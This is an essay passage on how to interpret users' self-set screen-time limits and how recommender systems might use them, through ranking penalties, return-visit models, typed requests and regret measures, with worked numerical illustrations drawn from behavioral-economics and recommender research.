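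The experiment gives reason not to treat a single choice about screen-time limits as someone's settled view. The same person might refuse a cap on a relaxed Sunday and want a strict one on Monday after scrolling until two in the morning. Monday's choice isn't necessarily the mistake. Dykstra thinks scarcity helps people imagine future scarcity, and if so, those who chose under pressure saw their needs more clearly. But people under pressure might also overestimate how much of the same trouble they will face. Dykstra compared people's choices, not how well they fared afterwards, so the experiment can't show which group chose better.

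### Adolescents

Judging both choices by the user's long-run preferences assumes that the user has such preferences. Allcott and colleagues suggest that adolescents may not yet have worked out how much social media is good for them in the long run. If so, they have no firm long-run view against which to judge either choice. A 15-year-old may set a strict limit and change their mind by next term, or set no limit without being content with their use.

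Some limits that teenagers set are still informative. A teenager who blocks a video app during exam week has a definite goal and will soon find out whether the block helped, so their choice deserves much the same respect as an adult's. A rule about how much of their youth to spend online is different, because it depends on what they will come to value, and using the app may affect that.

When parents or governments set screen-time limits for adolescents, they can't usually claim to be enforcing the young person's own preference. They need to argue from the effects of screen use on sleep, schoolwork, friendships and health. These arguments can be good, but they don't all favour less use. Allcott and colleagues note that young people may be more prone to habit formation but may also gain more from social media, through entertainment and contact with people like themselves. They consider it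 unclear whether no use is better for young people than unregulated use.

### When a limit deserves more weight

The arguments so far don't support a general rule that a choice made in advance outranks one made in the moment. They do suggest what to look for when judging a particular limit, because each kind of mistake produces different evidence.

A limit deserves more weight if the user knew, when they set it, roughly how long they spent on the app, what they did there and what would happen when time ran out. That knowledge makes it less likely that they were copying someone else's number or guessing at their own habits.

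It also helps if the user has made the choice more than once, on different days and in different moods. Schelling suggests that if people kept signing contracts in haste, the law could require them to ratify each contract three times at set intervals. Similarly, a user could confirm a cap on a Sunday afternoon and again on a weekday evening. The same caution can apply to loosening a limit. Schelling (1984), in *Self-command in practice, in policy, and in a theory of rational choice*, recommends rules that require notice before a relapse and let the person withdraw the notice.

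Experience with a limit matters because people can then judge it from memory instead of predicting its effects. Someone who has run into the cap a dozen times knows what it is like to stop in the middle of a series, and what they do with the time instead. If they keep the cap, they probably aren't underestimating what they give up, though they may just have forgotten to remove it. Actively renewing the limit is therefore better evidence than leaving it in place.

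The last piece of evidence is whether the user endorses the limit in hindsight. Ahab's thanks show why this can't be decisive, and a user who is tired the next morning is likely to side with the limit. Asking a few days later, with separate questions about ordinary and special evenings, would give a fairer answer.

A person could meet all four conditions and still be too hard on themselves. But the conditions guard against different mistakes, and they are the sort of reasons that Bernheim and Rangel ask for before anyone discounts a choice. How many to require depends on how hard the limit is to override. A reminder that takes one tap to dismiss needs very little support, but a block that nobody can lift needs a lot because, as Schelling warns, emergencies will arise and people will learn things they didn't know when they set the limit.

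Suppose a nurse sees that she averages 70 minutes a day on short videos and sets a cap of 30. Over the next two months she confirms it twice, reaches it often, and says on a quiet weekend that she would set it again. If she dismisses it on an ordinary Tuesday, we have good reason to call that a lapse. But suppose she also dismisses it after every late shift, still wants the videos when she has to wait ten minutes for them, and is glad a week later that she watched. Like the cap, those overrides are informed and repeated, and she endorses them later, so they deserve as much weight. The cap should probably be looser on nights she works late.

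## How a recommender system should read and use a limit

Suppose the engineers who run the app's recommender system learn that the nurse has set a 30-minute cap on short videos. They could enforce it by having the app interrupt her at 30 minutes, as she asked. They could treat it as evidence about what she values, conclude that she gets little from her fortieth minute, and change what they recommend. Or they could use it as a training label, a mark on past data from which a system learns which outcomes to seek or avoid. Her minutes beyond the cap would then count as bad examples when the system learns what to show her and people like her.

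The app can enforce her limit without knowing why she wants to stop at 30 minutes. For the other two uses, it needs a model of why people set limits. If she set the limit because she gets absorbed and loses sleep, the later minutes are probably worth little to her. If she set it to save mobile data, they may be worth as much as the earlier ones.

A mistake in training also affects more people than a mistake in enforcement. The nurse notices if the app enforces a cap she no longer wants, and she can change it. But if engineers misread the cap and train on it, they change the recommendations of people who never set a limit and can't find out why their feed changed.

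### How the design changes what a limit means

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 percent of an app's users overuse it by their own standard. If the company buries the limit tool in a settings menu, 6 percent of the overusers and 2 percent of the other users set a limit. If a prompt instead guides every user through the choice, 95 percent of the overusers and 80 percent of the other users set one.

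| | Buried tool | Guided prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Overusers who set a limit, per 1,000 users | 36 of 600 | 570 of 600 |
| Other users who set a limit, per 1,000 users | 8 of 400 | 320 of 400 |
| Chance that a user with a limit overuses | 82% | 64% |
| Chance that a user without a limit overuses | 59% | 27% |

The overall uptake rates of 4.4 and 89 percent are close to those before and during the Phone Dashboard experiment, but the split between overusers and others is made up.

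The calculation uses Bayes' rule. Before anyone sets a limit, the odds that a user overuses are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Seeing a limit multiplies those odds by the rate at which overusers set limits divided by the rate for everyone else. With the buried tool, that ratio is 6/2 = 3, so the odds rise to 4.5, which is a probability of 82 percent. With the guided prompt, the ratio is only 95/80, or about 1.2, so the probability rises only from 60 to 64 percent.

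Declining a guided prompt is better evidence that a user is content with their screen time than not setting a limit in a buried tool. Hardly anyone finds the buried tool, so not using it is evidence of almost nothing, and 59 percent of the people without a limit (564 of 956) still overuse. But more than a quarter of those who decline a guided prompt also overuse. They might be naive users who expect to stop on their own. A missing limit is therefore not consent to unlimited use in either design.

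A model fitted under one design can therefore fail under another. Suppose the company replaces the buried tool with the prompt but keeps assuming that 82 percent of people with limits overuse the app. It would expect about 730 overusers among the 890 people with limits, when there are 570. Engineers who want to learn from limits need to record how the app offered each one. They also need an independent measure of overuse. For example, they could ask a random sample of users, with and without limits, how long they would like to spend on the app.

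### Why watching behavior is not enough

Limits are hard to interpret, but engineers can't rely on session length instead to detect overuse. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows why session length can't reveal overuse, even to a platform that cares only about its users' welfare.

In the model, the user has two parts. System 1 is impulsive and moves on to the next item whenever the last one appealed to it. System 2 looks ahead, but it decides whether to leave only when the last item didn't appeal to system 1. The model assumes that system 2's preferences are the user's real ones, which critics of the idea of a hidden rational self would dispute.

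Four numbers describe a session. While system 2 is interested, each item is worth v̄ to it on average. The time spent on an item would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, system 2 wants to continue with probability q, and the item hooks system 1 with probability p, which the paper calls moreishness. Sessions start with a part that the user wants, followed by a tail that only system 1 wants. For a user who visits at all, the averages are

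items consumed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Take v̄ = 3, W = 1, q = 0.8 and p = 0. The user watches 5 items on average and gets a value of 10. Then the platform changes its content and the average session doubles to 10 items. If the change raised q to 0.9, the user wants all 10 items and the value doubles to 20. If it raised p to 5/6, the user still wants only 5 items, watches 5 more on impulse, and gets a value of 5. The platform records the same average session length in both cases.

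If p keeps rising, sessions lengthen until they average 15 items and the user's value has fallen to zero. If p rises further, the user stops visiting, so a company that tracked only engagement would see it climb steadily and then drop to zero.

A limit can help tell the two cases apart, because a user who wants 10 items has no self-control reason to set a cap of 5. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they want to spend and comparing the answer with the time they do spend. A limit gives a rough version of that answer without a survey. In the model, the gap between the two times is p/(1 − p), so it measures moreishness. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimizing the gap, though, because it's zero for someone who avoids the platform altogether.

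They also propose reading voluntary restrictions in aggregate. If more and more users add break reminders to their feeds while the platform optimizes for engagement, the platform can infer that the extra engagement is coming at users' expense. It can do this without judging any individual, but it has to keep the tool equally easy to find, because in the illustration above, a change of menu alone raised uptake from 4.4 to 89 percent.

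The inference also depends on system 2 foreseeing what system 1 will do. Users in the model are sophisticated in this sense, but many real users are at least partly naive and would not add a reminder however moreish the content became. A rise in uptake is therefore stronger evidence that things are getting worse than low uptake is that they are fine.

In the model, a break is an item with low value and low moreishness, which gives system 2 a chance to take over. Users then carry on if they still want more and leave if they were only hooked. If many people leave right after a break, the content before it was probably moreish. By the same logic, overriding a soft limit would be a sign of real interest. That holds only if the limit's message interrupts system 1, and a message that people can dismiss in a second without thinking may not do so. The assumption is more plausible when people have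 to request an override and wait for it.

A hard limit has a different problem in this model, because the number of items people want varies from session to session. When q is 0.8, people want 5 items on average, but in about a third of sessions (0.8⁵ = 0.33) they want more than 5. A hard cap of 5 would end those sessions too early.

### A ranking score with a penalty

Many recommender systems rank items by a score that adds up predictions with different weights. Brown reproduces a simplified formula of this kind, in which an item gains points for expected viewing time and for the probability that the user will like, comment on or share it. It loses points if it is likely to be clickbait, low-quality news or the work of a fake account. Engineers could subtract a penalty for time beyond a limit in the same way:

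score = E − w × max(0, m − L)

Here E is the item's score without the penalty. L is the user's limit in minutes, m is the total time that the system predicts the user will spend that day if the app shows this item next, and w is the penalty for each minute over the limit. If the user is likely to stop before the limit, the score doesn't change.

If E awards 1 point for each further minute of viewing, the penalty makes the system disfavor items that carry the user past the limit only when w is above 1. With w at 0.5, each minute past the limit still earns half a point, so the system keeps favoring those items.

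One way to choose w is to ask how credible the limit is. Let c be the probability that a minute past the limit is one the user would rather not have spent. If a wanted minute is worth 1 point and an unwanted minute costs 1 point, the expected value of a minute past the limit is

(1 − c) − c = 1 − 2c

E already includes 1 point for that minute, so a penalty of w = 2c brings the total to 1 − 2c. If the limit is certain to be right (c = 1), w is 2. If it has an even chance of being right (c = 0.5), w is 1, and the system gains nothing from keeping the user past the limit.

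As a crude start, engineers might set c equal to the chance that a user with a limit overuses. In the illustration, w would then be 1.64 for limits set with the buried tool and 1.28 for limits set after the guided prompt. They could then raise c for a user who keeps confirming the limit, and lower it for the kinds of evening when the user still endorses the overrides afterwards.

For the nurse, c might be 0.9 on an ordinary evening and 0.3 after a late shift, which makes w 1.8 and 0.6. Suppose she has watched for 26 minutes and the system can show her one of two videos. A recipe, after which people usually leave, would lead to 4 more minutes of watching. The opening of a serial would lead to 15 more minutes, 11 of them past her limit. The recipe scores 4 on either evening. The serial scores 15 − 1.8 × 11 = −4.8 on an ordinary evening and 15 − 0.6 × 11 = 8.4 after a late shift. The system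 would therefore show her the recipe on an ordinary evening and the serial after a late shift.

This is only a sketch. It needs a forecast of how long each item will keep someone watching, and that forecast will often be wrong. It also assumes that an unwanted minute does as much harm as a wanted minute does good. For someone who has to get up at five, an unwanted minute could easily do more harm than that.

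### What a cap on minutes leaves out

A cap on minutes doesn't show which items the user didn't want. Suppose the nurse watches 20 minutes of cooking lessons, then 20 minutes of celebrity gossip. If engineers label everything after minute 30 as unwanted, the system learns that she dislikes the second half of the gossip but not the first. If she had watched in the opposite order, it would have learned that she dislikes cooking lessons. Across many users, this rule would label as unwanted whatever people tend to watch late in a session, such as quiet music before bed.

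Designers have better ways to find out which content is the problem. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a platform that introduces autoplay and sees viewing of celebrity gossip rise much more than viewing of science videos. Autoplay makes system 2 less likely to regain control, so the gossip is probably more moreish. They point out that the designer can't draw this conclusion from the data alone and must also understand what autoplay does.

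The penalty also doesn't account for what people do after they leave the app. In the Phone Dashboard experiment, more than half of the time that limits cut from the six tempting apps went to other apps on the phone. A video app could keep every user within their limit without much changing how they spend their evenings.

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, build this alternative into the recommender's goal. In their model, each option has enrichment, which is its real value to the user, and temptation, which is its immediate appeal. The user picks the option with the highest

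λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

where λ (lambda) is the weight the user gives to enrichment when choosing. The options include something off the platform as well as the items it recommends. The recommender's goal is to maximize the enrichment of whatever the user ends up doing, on the platform or off it.

An example with invented numbers shows how the best recommendation depends on the alternative. Here λ is 0.4.

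| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Light comedy | 5 | 7 | 6.2 |
| Scrolling another app | 1 | 8 | 5.2 |
| Sleep | 9 | 1 | 4.2 |

If the user's alternative is another app and the system recommends only the documentary, the user leaves to scroll and gets 1 unit of enrichment. The comedy would hold their attention and give them 5. If the alternative is sleep, the user would choose either video over going to bed, but sleep is worth more than either, so it is best to recommend nothing. Anwar and colleagues draw the same contrast between someone who would otherwise be doomscrolling and a student putting off exam preparation.

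A limit that closes the app at bedtime suggests that the user's best alternative is valuable at that hour, so the app probably has less to offer by comparison. But the limit doesn't show that the user will take that alternative, and the platform usually can't see whether they went to sleep or opened something else.

The model applies less widely than its goal suggests. The proof that its strategy is best assumes that the platform knows how enriching and tempting every option is, and how likely each alternative is to be available. Anwar and colleagues tested the model in simulations and on MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings. They also say that it suits YouTube or Netflix, where people choose what to watch, better than social feeds, where people consume each item almost as soon as it appears. A feed of short videos is probably closer to a social feed.

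### When engagement still pays

In the penalised score, the penalty begins only at the limit. Every minute before that earns a point, so the system gains 10 points by keeping a user who would have stopped after 20 minutes until minute 30. A system that learns from this score could favor items that are hard to leave in the minutes before the limit.

Overrides raise a similar problem. Suppose the penalty disappears once the user overrides the limit, and the average override leads to 20 more minutes. Each override is then worth 20 points. If a cliffhanger at minute 29 makes an override more likely, the system is rewarded for showing one. If the company tests several versions of the message, the one with the largest "keep watching" button may win. Keeping the penalty in place after an override would remove most or all of this reward while still letting the user carry on watching.

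The company could also raise its total score, without making anyone better off, by making the limit tool harder to find. In the illustration with 1,000 users, moving the tool from the guided prompt to the settings menu cuts the number of people whose extra minutes carry a penalty from 890 to 44.

These are predictions from the incentives, not reports of what any company has done. They suggest engineers should keep the placement of the tool, the wording of the message and the override button out of tests that reward engagement, and could instead test those features by asking people a few days later whether the limit worked as they had wanted.

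Even a system that suggests breaks can be built to serve engagement. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) describes a model in which a user's interest declines with extended use, and satisfying recommendations bring the user back sooner. The system schedules breaks to sustain long-term engagement. This may well be healthier than an endless feed, but the break that best sustains engagement might come at minute 50, even if the user asked to stop at minute 30.

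### Return visits, instructions and regret

Few people set limits on ordinary phones, so engineers would need other signals even if they knew exactly how to interpret a limit. One possible signal is whether people come back. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) assume that a useful session makes a person more likely to return and that this effect lasts a long time, while the effect of a merely tempting session soon fades.

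They express this with a Hawkes process, a model in which each past event temporarily raises the rate of new ones. Every session adds two boosts to the rate at which the user returns, one from usefulness that fades slowly and one from impulse that fades fast. Each boost takes the form αβe^(−βt), where t is the time since the session, α (alpha) is the number of extra visits the boost eventually produces, and β (unrelated to the β used for present bias) is how fast it fades.

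Suppose that each boost eventually produces 0.3 extra visits, and that β is 2 per day for impulse and 0.1 per day for usefulness. Right after the session, impulse adds 0.6 visits a day and usefulness only 0.03. Three days later, impulse adds about 0.001 and usefulness about 0.022. The pattern of returns over days therefore contains information that one session doesn't. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a system can separate the two boosts using records of past visits and then rank items by usefulness alone.

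Return visits have an advantage over limits, because every user produces them without opening a settings menu. But the experiments used synthetic data generated from assumptions about users. The model also leaves out long-term addiction, in which people return whether or not their last visit was any good. That omission is serious for scrolling, because someone who opens an app every night out of habit and regrets it every morning would look like a satisfied user. If that person also has a strict limit, the limit is a useful warning that their return visits may not mean they are satisfied.

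Natural-language instructions are better at identifying unwanted content. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, present a system in which users type requests, such as asking not to see political content after 8 p.m. It calculates

score = usual score + w × v

where v is how well the item fits the request and w sets the balance between the request and predicted engagement. To estimate v, the researchers had a large language model judge how well many films matched many simulated requests. They then trained a smaller, faster model to reproduce those judgments, so that the recommendations could change as soon as the user typed something new.

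They tested it with 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site. Each person looked for films for eight minutes with ordinary genre and decade filters, and for eight minutes with the filters plus typed requests, in varying order. Requests raised the average rating for control from 4.4 to 5.4 and for satisfaction from 4.9 to 5.7, both on a scale of 1 to 7. People marked 16 percent of the recommended films as interesting with requests and 14 percent without, not a significant difference.

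The study shows that people like being able to say what they want when choosing films over eight minutes. It doesn't show whether their requests would help them late at night, when they could use the same text box to ask for more of what they had ruled out that morning. Carroll and colleagues note that Letterboxd users tend to be film enthusiasts. They also leave requests about the feed as a whole, such as a fixed share for one kind of content, to future work. A daily cap is such a request, because it applies to total viewing rather than to any single video. People could therefore use typed requests to specify the kind of content they want and limits to specify the amount.

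Regret is closer to what a limit is meant to prevent. *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) followed 21 Android users for a week and collected survey answers about 1,445 social media sessions. The perceived gap between intended and actual time spent predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did (coefficients of 0.76 and 0.36). With both in the same model, the coefficient for length fell to 0.18. Regret was also higher at night and after people had used productivity apps.

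This supports comparing behavior with a stated intention instead of treating all long sessions as bad. It also shows that a daily limit is a crude statement of intention. A user with a 30-minute cap may open the app meaning to stay for 2 minutes, stay for 25, and regret it without reaching the limit. Asking users when they open the app how long they mean to stay would catch that case, although they might soon tire of the question.

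The evidence is limited because most participants were undergraduates, and because a person who already regrets a session may wrongly remember having intended a shorter one. Ahmed and colleagues also tested a model that used phone records and smartwatch data to predict regret before a session began. Given one session with above-average regret for that person and one without, the model identified the more regretted session about 74 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The smartwatch data added less than one percentage point. Predictions reached the researchers' threshold of 70 percent for only 5 of the 19 people with enough smartwatch data, so an app that relied on them would often interrupt the wrong sessions.

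### Letting users change the design

A company can let people change what they dislike about an app instead of trying to infer it. Timko and Adena (2026), in *The impact of behavioral design and users’ choice on smartphone app usage*, tested this with a news app built for the purpose. One version was plain. Another had features meant to increase use, including personalized algorithms, game-like rewards and tailored notifications. The third had the same features but explained them simply and let users adjust, ignore or disable them.

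According to 190 Research Blog's *The Cost of Captured Attention*, people with the plain version of the app used it for less than five minutes a day, those with fixed features for nearly ten, and those with adjustable features for about six. Use fell more during the study in the adjustable group than in the other groups. About 74 percent of people in the adjustable group changed at least one default setting, such as how often the app sent notifications.

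People with fixed features used the app the most and were willing to pay the least for it, whether the researchers asked about subscriptions or donations. Letting people choose their features raised their willingness to pay. So time spent and value moved in opposite directions, as they do when content becomes more moreish in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. Feature settings are also easier to interpret than a time limit. If someone turns off notifications but keeps personalized news, the company learns which feature bothered them.

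The study followed a modest sample of students for two weeks, so it can't show whether the effect on payment would last. It also doesn't show that choice would be profitable for a platform funded by advertising. Going from ten minutes a day to six would remove about 40 percent of the time in which people could see ads, and few users of free apps pay anything that could offset that loss. The result is most relevant to companies that already charge for subscriptions or could start to.

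### How far to defer to a limit

Deferring to the limit completely may go further than the user intended. A company that did so would enforce the cap, rank items to help the user stay under it, and treat every override as a lapse. The best argument for this is that the company has a financial interest in discounting limits, so it shouldn't judge which ones are sincere. But the nurse only asked the app to interrupt her at 30 minutes. She didn't ask for different videos at minute 10, and if she chose a soft limit, she also asked to be able to dismiss it.

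The company could instead combine the limit with other signals, namely return visits, typed requests and reports of regret. These signals have different weaknesses, so together they could distinguish cases that no single signal can, such as the nurse's ordinary evenings and her late shifts. The drawback is that users can't see how much weight each signal gets. A company that gave limits a weight of 0.1 could truthfully claim to take them into account while still rewarding its system for nearly every minute users spent past them. Estimating who struggles with self-control also produces sensitive information, which would be just as useful for selling to those people as for helping them.

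An app that enforces a limit without inferring anything from it avoids these problems. It does what the user told it to, and the user can check that it did. Enforcement can also work without any theory of why people scroll. Ahmed and colleagues cite a six-week field experiment with 280 people where the app One Sec, which adds a pause, cut app openings by 57 percent. They also cite a review that found strong lockouts work better than notifications, though many users find the lockouts frustrating.

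But enforcing the limit alone doesn't change the ranking. For the first 30 minutes, the system would keep choosing whatever was hardest to stop using, and then the app would ask the user to stop. People who set no limit would get no help, and they are the great majority when the tool is hard to find.

The most defensible approach is to enforce the limit first. The app should interrupt the user when they asked it to and make overriding exactly as hard as they chose, whatever the company thinks of their reasons. An estimate of the limit's credibility can affect the ranking, but it should never delay or remove the interruption. To keep the ranking from working against the limit, w should be at least 1 unless the user has said that some evenings are different. The app would lower w to 0.6 after the nurse's late shifts only once she had agreed to that.

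Limits are safer as evidence about preferences when taken in the aggregate. If more people start setting limits after a change to the ranking, and the tool for setting them hasn't moved within the app, engineers have a reason to look again at that change. Limits are close to useless as labels for individual videos, so a company that wants to know which videos people regret would do better to ask a sample of users.
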